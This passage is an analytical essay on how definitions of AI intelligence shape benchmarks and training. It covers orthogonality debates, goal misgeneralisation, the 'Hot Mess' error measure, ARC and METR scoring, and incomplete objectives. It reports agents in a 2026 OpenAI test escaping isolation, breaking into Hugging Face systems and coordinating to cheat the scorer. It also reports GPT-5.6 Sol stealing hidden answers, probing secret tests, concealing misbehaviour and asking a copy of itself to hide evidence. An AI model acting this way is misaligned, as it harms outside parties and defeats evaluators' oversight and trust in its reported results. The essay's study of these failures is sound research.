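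Müller and Cannon's argument fails when they infer that a machine able to question its goal would give it up. In their example, a general accepts defeat in one battle because she wants to win the war. She has widened her frame, but only to find better means to the same end. To judge whether the war was worth winning, she would need another standard, such as concern for the people living near the battlefield, and the ability to widen her frame does not provide one.

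Müller and Cannon came close to granting this in their exchanges with readers. They said they had no theory of goals, and that it was an open question whether an agent must keep some goal fixed to judge anything. They also said that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader objected that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The reader was right, because Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent can have, not what it can think about.

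The argument therefore needs only one sense of intelligence, skill at achieving goals across almost every domain. If a machine could become so skilled that people couldn't control it, and such skill doesn't guarantee safe goals, the machine poses a risk. This version also assumes less than Bostrom's thesis, because it doesn't require every goal to be possible. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, shows that great skill without a guarantee of safe goals is at least coherent in theory. It plans for every computable environment but, as Müller and Cannon themselves note, cannot revise its rewards. However, an idealised agent doesn't show what engineers could build.

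Müller and Cannon's criticism still exposes some weaknesses. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape control, not that it *would*, and Müller and Cannon replied that the argument might not need the stronger claim. A larger weakness is that the thesis could be true even if ordinary training almost never produced a capable machine with a dangerous goal.

Häggström's defence also relies on agents having a single stable final goal. People don't seem to have one, and he suggests that our flexibility may reflect confusion about what we want rather than greater intelligence, but he offers no experiment to show this. Researchers can test whether AI systems have stable goals.

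### Loosemore and Bensinger

In 2012 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore criticised a story in which engineers tell a machine to make people happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He said the story commits the fallacy of the dumb superintelligence, because the machine is clever enough to overpower humanity but doesn't realise that this is not what anyone meant, even when people beg it to stop. Loosemore thought a machine that misunderstood its makers so badly would make similar mistakes elsewhere, so it would not be intelligent and would be unlikely to become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

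Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that a machine may understand exactly what its makers wanted, but it acts on the goal they gave it. Similarly, people who use contraception know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but this gives them no reason to have any. Understanding what its makers mean doesn't make a machine care about it, so makers who want it to do what they mean have to make it care.

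Loosemore's argument works for a machine that treats its instructions as evidence of what people want, as Russell's proposed machines would. For that machine, users' horror is good evidence that it has made a mistake. The argument doesn't work for a machine whose training rewarded a high happiness score, because the users' horror wouldn't lower the score. Loosemore is still right that such a machine is unlikely to cause harm through a simple misunderstanding. A developer who tests only whether a system understands instructions could therefore miss the failure that Bensinger describes.

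### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments on agents that were trained on one goal and seemed to pursue another afterwards, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one, an agent played CoinRun, a video game where the player must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but during training running to the right had always earned the same reward.

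Goal-neutral definitions classify this agent's behaviour differently. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent scores badly when the coin moves, so its behaviour is a failure of intelligence. On Sutton's view, the agent's goal may be to reach the right-hand end, which it does very well. The same run would then be a success in capability but a failure of alignment.

Both descriptions are useful, but the second is better for predicting what the agent will do next. The experiment showed that a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong thing. Because it involved a small agent in a simple game, it did not show how often larger systems do this.

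### Consistent and inconsistent errors

To see which kind of failure is more common in larger systems, researchers can ask a model the same question many times. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a muddled one should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measure:

Error = Bias² + Variance

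Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no consistent direction. For example, suppose a warehouse asks four models to order 100 boxes, many times over:

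| Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last model is by far the best but has the highest possible error-incoherence, because the measure describes the kind of mistakes a model makes, not their number or size.

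Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems to fix by writing code, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the measure based on the probabilities the model gave each answer. For code, they recorded which automatic checks it passed.

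Hägele and colleagues' most robust result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors tended to become less consistent, but Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned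 to follow a steady path to it.

Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. For o4-mini on the science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. Averaging is easy with exam questions but not with actions such as deleting a file, which usually can't be undone and retried.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI system is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. On a goal-neutral definition, this catastrophe would be a failure of capability, so capability failures are not necessarily less serious than failures that come from bad goals.

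### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, objects that the measure isn't what most people mean by incoherence. A superhuman system that made very few mistakes could have high error-incoherence, like the last model in the warehouse example, and still pursue a goal effectively. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment.

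RobertM also points out that a model may be biased because it lacks ability. A model that always makes the same mistake in a physics problem may have learned the physics incorrectly. The small models that imitated an optimiser were biased in this way, so the fall in their bias is weak evidence about whether larger models will have dangerous goals.

Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper, defends the measure as a way to predict how a powerful but imperfect system will fail. He says a deceptive system with a secret aim would count as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome its makers didn't want. He is right if the researchers measure that outcome. But if the system behaves well during the test in order to be released, they have no error to divide into bias and variance.

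The finding about reasoning length has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one. The questions themselves would then make mistakes more varied in longer attempts, whichever model answered them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors can have at least three causes, each with its own remedy.

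These objections don't undermine the correlation between long reasoning and inconsistent errors, but they weaken the inference from it to future AI. A consistent error may also come from either a wrong goal or a misunderstanding, so the measure alone can't distinguish failures of alignment from failures of capability. Its results also depend on what counts as the outcome. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a consistent goal, but he would be rated inconsistent if the outcome measured were his choice of window.

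Hägele and colleagues separate two possible sources of bias. A model's behaviour can differ from what its training rewards, and what its training rewards can differ from what its makers intended. They believe their own tasks had little of the second problem, since the correct answer was also the one the makers wanted. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would account for most of the errors of very capable models. The hospital system that removed patients from the list would be an example if its training had rewarded a low average.

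### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models on a difficult set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. He found that they worked out within four hours a way to cheat on any task in the test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

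The agents do not seem to have been hostile. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating as a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it. This is close to the failure Hägele and colleagues worried about, in which training rewards the wrong thing.

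Bensinger's distinction also fits what happened. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued. They understood the limits well enough to doubt that they were allowed to cross them. A model's written reasoning isn't a perfect record of why it acts, and the agents also influenced one another through the message board. Still, this is hard to describe as a simple failure to understand what people wanted.

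On a goal-neutral definition, the agents showed considerable intelligence in breaking into well-defended systems, though they did so for the wrong goal. Judged by the goal of a higher score, however, they wasted days because of a false belief. Most already had the answer that the test required, but they kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

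Someone who includes good judgement in intelligence would say that the agents that recognised a problem and carried on showed a failure of intelligence, however skilled the break-in was. On definitions based on sensing and coordination, the agents' record is mixed. They divided up the work and kept shared notes, but they also got in one another's way. Earlier in July, heavy use by agents had crashed the internal service that carried their messages. Like the boats in the bay, they had overused a shared resource that they depended on.

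### What each classification can hide

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. This conclusion is reasonable, but it could lead people to treat the agents' abilities as a separate and welcome achievement. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used enormous reasoning effort, and that some tried riskier strategies as they used more. Greater effort and skill made the misdirected goal more harmful. A developer who reports capability and alignment in separate documents should therefore also report how the harm changes as capability rises.

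The goal-neutral classification can also make the system's goal seem to be at fault, when somebody set up the conditions that encouraged that goal. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. An investigator who asks only what goal the agents pursued may not ask why they had so many tasks they couldn't solve honestly.

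A definition that includes good judgement directs attention to the goal, but it can make people complacent about the risks of greater skill. People who believe that a truly intelligent machine would see that its goal was wrong may expect the danger to shrink as machines improve. Loosemore's argument and the weak step in Müller and Cannon's both encourage that expectation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were highly capable and still went ahead. People can call them unintelligent for that, provided they don't also assume that a more capable model would have stopped.

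Definitions based on sensing and coordination can overlook harm to outsiders. Even if the agents had coordinated perfectly and looked after every service they relied on, Hugging Face would have been no better off. But these definitions can reveal failures in the organisation around a model. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board, along with some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The company had sensed the problem but failed to pass the information to the people who needed it, which an investigation of the model alone would miss.

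## How a definition shapes a test

The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer never made. A scorer is a set of rules that somebody wrote, late in a process that starts with a definition. The designer of a benchmark chooses tasks to represent the defined quality, sets the conditions under which systems attempt them, decides what counts as success, and then weights and adds up the results. Two designers who agree on the definition can still make these choices differently and end up with very different scores.

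### From definition to score

The construct validity of a test is how far it measures the quality its designers say it measures. Predicting later success is one check on validity. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also list whether the test fits a coherent theory of the quality, agrees with other accepted measures of it, and gives results that hold outside the laboratory. AI researchers often settle for an easier check, testing a model on part of a dataset that they held back during training. The held-back examples come from the same collection as the rest, so a good result is weak evidence about how the model will do elsewhere.

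To recognise objects, computers rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, and the usual image recognition benchmarks don't penalise this. A model that recognises cats by their fur could score well on photographs and fail on a line drawing.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that ethical values should inform benchmark design, and compare two tests of language models. SuperGLUE's designers present its eight tasks as a measure of progress towards general-purpose understanding of English. Critics say the designers of such tests tend to pick whatever tasks are easily available. HELM starts from uses of language models that matter to society, and its tasks include detecting abusive comments. HELM's designers acknowledge that choosing tasks means deciding which abilities to encourage.

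Setting the test conditions also involves a value judgement. Researchers have put far more money and effort into neural networks than into rival kinds of model. A benchmark can compare models as they are now or, at least in principle, as they would be after equal investment. A company buying a system needs to know how models perform now, while a research funder may care more about what a neglected kind of model could become.

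Success is hard to define when people disagree about the right answer. What counts as abusive varies between countries, so a designer who gives every comment a single correct label has to favour some people's judgement over others'. The designer's last step is to weight the results. SuperGLUE averages its eight tasks into one number, whereas HELM reports several measures side by side, which shows the trade-offs but makes it harder to name a winner. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that no leaderboard is value-neutral. This is true of the choice of weights, although averaging scores on eight language tasks does not mean endorsing any goal.

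### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that most AI benchmarks measure skill, which developers can supply through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been good at learning it, but a chess program's developers may have supplied its skill in these ways. Playing chess well is therefore much better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine.

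Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills, at valuable tasks that require it to adapt. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over all tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω (omega) is the value of reaching that level.
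- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum Σ covers all such courses, so a system that only sometimes succeeds gets a lower score.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the system's built-in knowledge and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.
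- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system's built-in knowledge already supplies.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system receives during training.

GD, P and E are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose the shortest program that sorts a warehouse's parcels well is 1,000 bits long. A system's built-in knowledge supplies 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. The simplest program that fits the training examples supplies another 400, which leaves 400 missing, so GD is 0.4. A quick learner needs 400 bits of relevant information to learn the task, so its E is 0.4 and its efficiency is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A slow learner has to see the same information twice, so its E is 0.8 and its efficiency is 0.4/1.0, or 0.4, although it sorts parcels equally well in the end. If the developers had written the whole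 sorting program into a third system, nothing would be missing, so its GD and efficiency would both be 0.

Chollet calls the values in ω subjective. To evaluate human-like intelligence, he would give a high value to tasks that matter in human life and no value to irrelevant ones. Choosing different values can reverse a ranking, as with the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. But Legg and Hutter derive their weights from program length, while Chollet asks people to decide what matters.

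The formula also limits what those people can express, because ω can't be negative. Someone who disapproves of forgery can give it a value of zero, but a system that quickly learns to forge signatures then neither gains nor loses by it. A definition that includes good judgement could count the forgery against the system.

Chollet mentions that others could add other kinds of efficiency to the formula, including "risk efficiency", which would favour safer ways of learning. He means risks to the learner, such as those an animal faces when it explores unfamiliar ground. A self-driving car that learned in ways that frightened cyclists would do well on this measure as long as the car itself was safe.

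### The ARC puzzles

The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate exactly, so Chollet built a test that follows it loosely. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three input grids with their matching outputs, and the test-taker has to find the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. In another, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker has three attempts to get every square right.

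Most parts of the formula have a counterpart in the design. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits experience. To control for built-in knowledge, the puzzles assume only what Chollet thinks people have from birth, such as ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry. They use no words or even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean. Each puzzle is unique, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them. The value of a task has no counterpart, because every puzzle counts equally towards the score, which is the share of puzzles the system solves.

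Systems with similar scores can also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle solved it. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

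A more basic doubt is whether solving the puzzles amounts to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. Chollet says an ideal benchmark should show how well its scores predict success at a range of real-world tasks. If people who are good at grid puzzles also learn new jobs quickly, that supports using the test on people, but researchers would have to check the link separately for machines.

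### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with short games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Inferring the goal means finding out what completes a level, not deciding whether the game is worth playing. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so it measures one kind of efficiency directly. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it.

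In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each came from a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The table gives the scores at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
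|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model. The 62.7% result therefore measures how well the model does when it has to manage its own notes, while the 99.9% result reflects the model and OpenAI's memory features together.

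The choice of harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the Provider Adapter with effort set to none beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. It also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the model was the same in both tests, so the new set-up must have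 caused most of the increase. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

Both have a point, because the two set-ups measure different things. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning is a strange basis for comparing the model with her. A developer choosing a model to run in its own software, without OpenAI's memory features, would learn more from the Standard score. The comparison that spread most widely, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two set-ups. TNW, which admits that it also published the comparison, explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

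Even the cost of a human player depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculates that the electricity needed to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. An employer would use a figure closer to the first, because employers have to pay wages.

Several models now have nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also shows how much the choice of tasks matters within one family of tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they score 72.44% and 2.55%. The page doesn't list the harness used for each score, so the harness may explain part of the gap. But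 all three tests grew out of the same definition, and anyone who had seen only the first two would have judged these models about equally intelligent.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in five minutes, but it would fail at about half of such tasks.

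When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for such attempts:

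| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if METR leaves out those four attempts, and 70% if METR counts them as successes. Depending on the rule, 40 hours is therefore above, at or below the model's time horizon.

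METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. All of them depend on how well it detected the cheating. Leaving the attempts out, which seems like a neutral compromise, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The usual rule gives the narrowest interval, but it treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated, and the model may have been able to solve some of those honestly. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

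Each of the three rules also fits a different idea of success. If the goal is to make the scorer record a pass, a model that steals the answer has succeeded, and a strictly goal-neutral definition gives no reason to deduct points. If the goal is to write working software within the rules, stealing the answer is a failure. If the question is what the model could do without cheating, the stolen answers count as missing data. METR's usual rule is sensible for someone who wants to delegate work, but it may understate what a model could do for someone who doesn't mind how it gets results.

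METR had to rely on other evidence, namely benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. This evidence led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

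### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a person instead of a task, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, the researchers adapt psychologists' tests for people and group them into ten domains, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

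| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, a pattern that would be very unusual in a person. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, but a language model's needn't be, so testing each ability separately is a good design choice.

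Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall to about 44. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, it would be about 97. The weights within each domain are just as debatable. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as pointer fluency, which includes drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

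Adding the domains together also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a simple sum. They describe a system that scores 90 in total but has a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for an alternative to the ordinary average. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. A single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero, which seems too harsh for a system that can do so much.

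Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory differently from ARC Prize. They describe long context windows, which let a model keep a great deal of text in view, as a "contortion" that hides its lack of long-term memory, and external search tools as another. The Provider Adapter does something similar by carrying the model's earlier reasoning forward, but ARC Prize publishes the result as a score in its own right. Whether memory supplied from outside the model counts depends on whether the test is of the model alone or of the system that people use.

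The definition leaves out physical skills because it concerns the mind and not the body. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this removes six physical or sensory domains from the list of human abilities behind the score. The definition also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The test's examples are in English and reflect a particular education, with questions on the Congress of Vienna and the American civil rights movement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't neutral between cultures.

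The test barely covers conduct. Four of the 100 points depend on not inventing facts, and another two on understanding what other people know and believe, which helps with deceiving people as well as caring for them. None of the domains covers whether a system keeps its promises or can tell a good goal from a bad one, so a model could score 100 and still deceive every supplier it dealt with.

The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, so the scores may not reflect what current models can do. ARC-style puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points, so newer models would probably do better there. But their scores on these puzzles don't show whether they have also learned to store memories.

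Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of specifying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a new model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the exact questions. But it also means two graders may give different totals, whereas Chollet wants independent researchers to reach the same result.

### Whether conduct belongs inside the score

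Under METR's usual rule, breaking the rules lowers a model's time horizon, so the capability score partly measures conduct and is harder to interpret. Suppose one model never cheats and has a horizon of 10 hours. Another also gets 10 hours under this rule, but would get 40 if it solved the same tasks without cheating. A manager choosing a model might reasonably treat them as equals for now, but a government worried about how a model could be misused should treat the second as more capable.

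A test can't leave conduct out altogether either. METR could not estimate a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol until it had decided how to treat the stolen answers. It is better to report capability under more than one rule and describe conduct alongside it, as METR did. It gave three estimates and also reported that the model tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. In one kind of incident that OpenAI disclosed, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Readers can then decide how much the model's conduct matters for a particular use. The drawback is that the headline number spreads more widely than the description, as Astra's 99.9% did.

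A conduct score adds information only if it measures something other than ability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it for the finding that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computing used in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. If scores on a safety benchmark also rise with that computing, a better score may show only that the developer built a more capable model.

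Tests of truthfulness are especially prone to this problem because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. Andon Labs avoids much of this problem in Vending-Bench by not counting mistakes made out of ignorance as lies. Its results suggest that this kind of honesty doesn't depend only on ability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol earned similar balances, but only Sol lied. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a proper check would compare lying with general ability across dozens of models.

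A safety benchmark could still be useful even if the correlation were strong. A medical model that knows more about drug doses is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But the developer could not cite the improvement as evidence that its work on honesty or restraint had succeeded.

Ability can also improve a conduct score by helping a model avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. Those models might have stopped cheating or learned to hide it, and a tester would detect less cheating either way. METR says telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get when they test a model before its release.

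## From definition to what a system optimises

By the time an outside evaluator such as METR tests a model, its developer has already decided what to reward in training and which of several candidate models to keep, usually with some idea of what a good system is. If that idea leaves out a quality, training and selection can eliminate that quality without anyone deciding against it.

### How a quality gets lost

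Suppose a company defines a good programming assistant as one whose code passes automated tests. The definition leaves out whether people can read the code.

During training, the company rewards code that passes tests. Readability may still improve, because clear code is often easier to get right. But if a tangled shortcut passes more tests, training pushes the model towards the shortcut, because readability earns no reward of its own.

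The company then compares two candidate models. One passes 82% of the tests with tangled code, and the other passes 80% with clear code. The company keeps the model with the higher score. Nobody there dislikes clear code, but the score doesn't measure it. The company could end up with less readable code at this step even if training had no effect on readability.

Before release, programmers might tell a manager that they can't maintain the code the assistant writes. She can block the release, but to get clearer code the company would have to change the training reward or go back to the other candidate, if it kept a copy. If the release rules cover only security flaws, nobody has a formal reason to stop the launch.

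### An objective that leaves something out

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the story to introduce a mathematical model of incomplete objectives. A person cares about L qualities of the world but gives a machine an objective that counts only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The model makes four main assumptions:

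- More of any quality is better, if the others stay the same. U(s) is the true value to the person of a state of the world s.
- The qualities compete. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which combinations are possible, and more of any quality uses up some of the available room.
- Each quality has a floor, which is the lowest level it can reach.
- The machine keeps improving its objective and in the end gets as close as one likes to the best score that the constraint allows. It has no other connection to what the person wants.

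If the machine settles on a final state, every quality that its objective omits will therefore be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted quality slightly and use the room this frees to increase one that the objective counts. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

That outcome may be tolerable if the floor is high. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers the cases where it isn't. It shows that the true value eventually falls to any given level u, or lower, under two conditions. The first is that at least one omitted quality has a low enough floor, and a lower u requires a lower floor. The second is that, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. In this setting, that means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.

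If both conditions hold, neither the person's choice of which qualities to include nor the machine's method of optimising affects the eventual outcome. If the set isn't compact, someone can construct an incomplete objective that the machine can optimise as far as possible while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level. Compactness is common, though. Under some technical assumptions, the set is compact if each quality has diminishing returns, so that every extra unit adds less true value for the room it takes up.

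### Sharing out twelve units

A toy case makes this easier to follow. A machine shares 12 units among three qualities, and the true value is the sum of their square roots. An even split gives √4 + √4 + √4 = 6, which is the best possible result. The machine's objective counts only the first two qualities. Suppose it starts with most of the units in the third:

| Units in each quality | Score on the objective | True value |
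|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The first few steps raise the true value, because the two counted qualities were scarce. After the even split, the objective's score rises from 4 to 4.90 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.90. Someone who saw only the score would think the machine had improved throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so they leave out well-being and diversity. As the system optimises the other two, the true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens whichever two qualities the designers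 choose.

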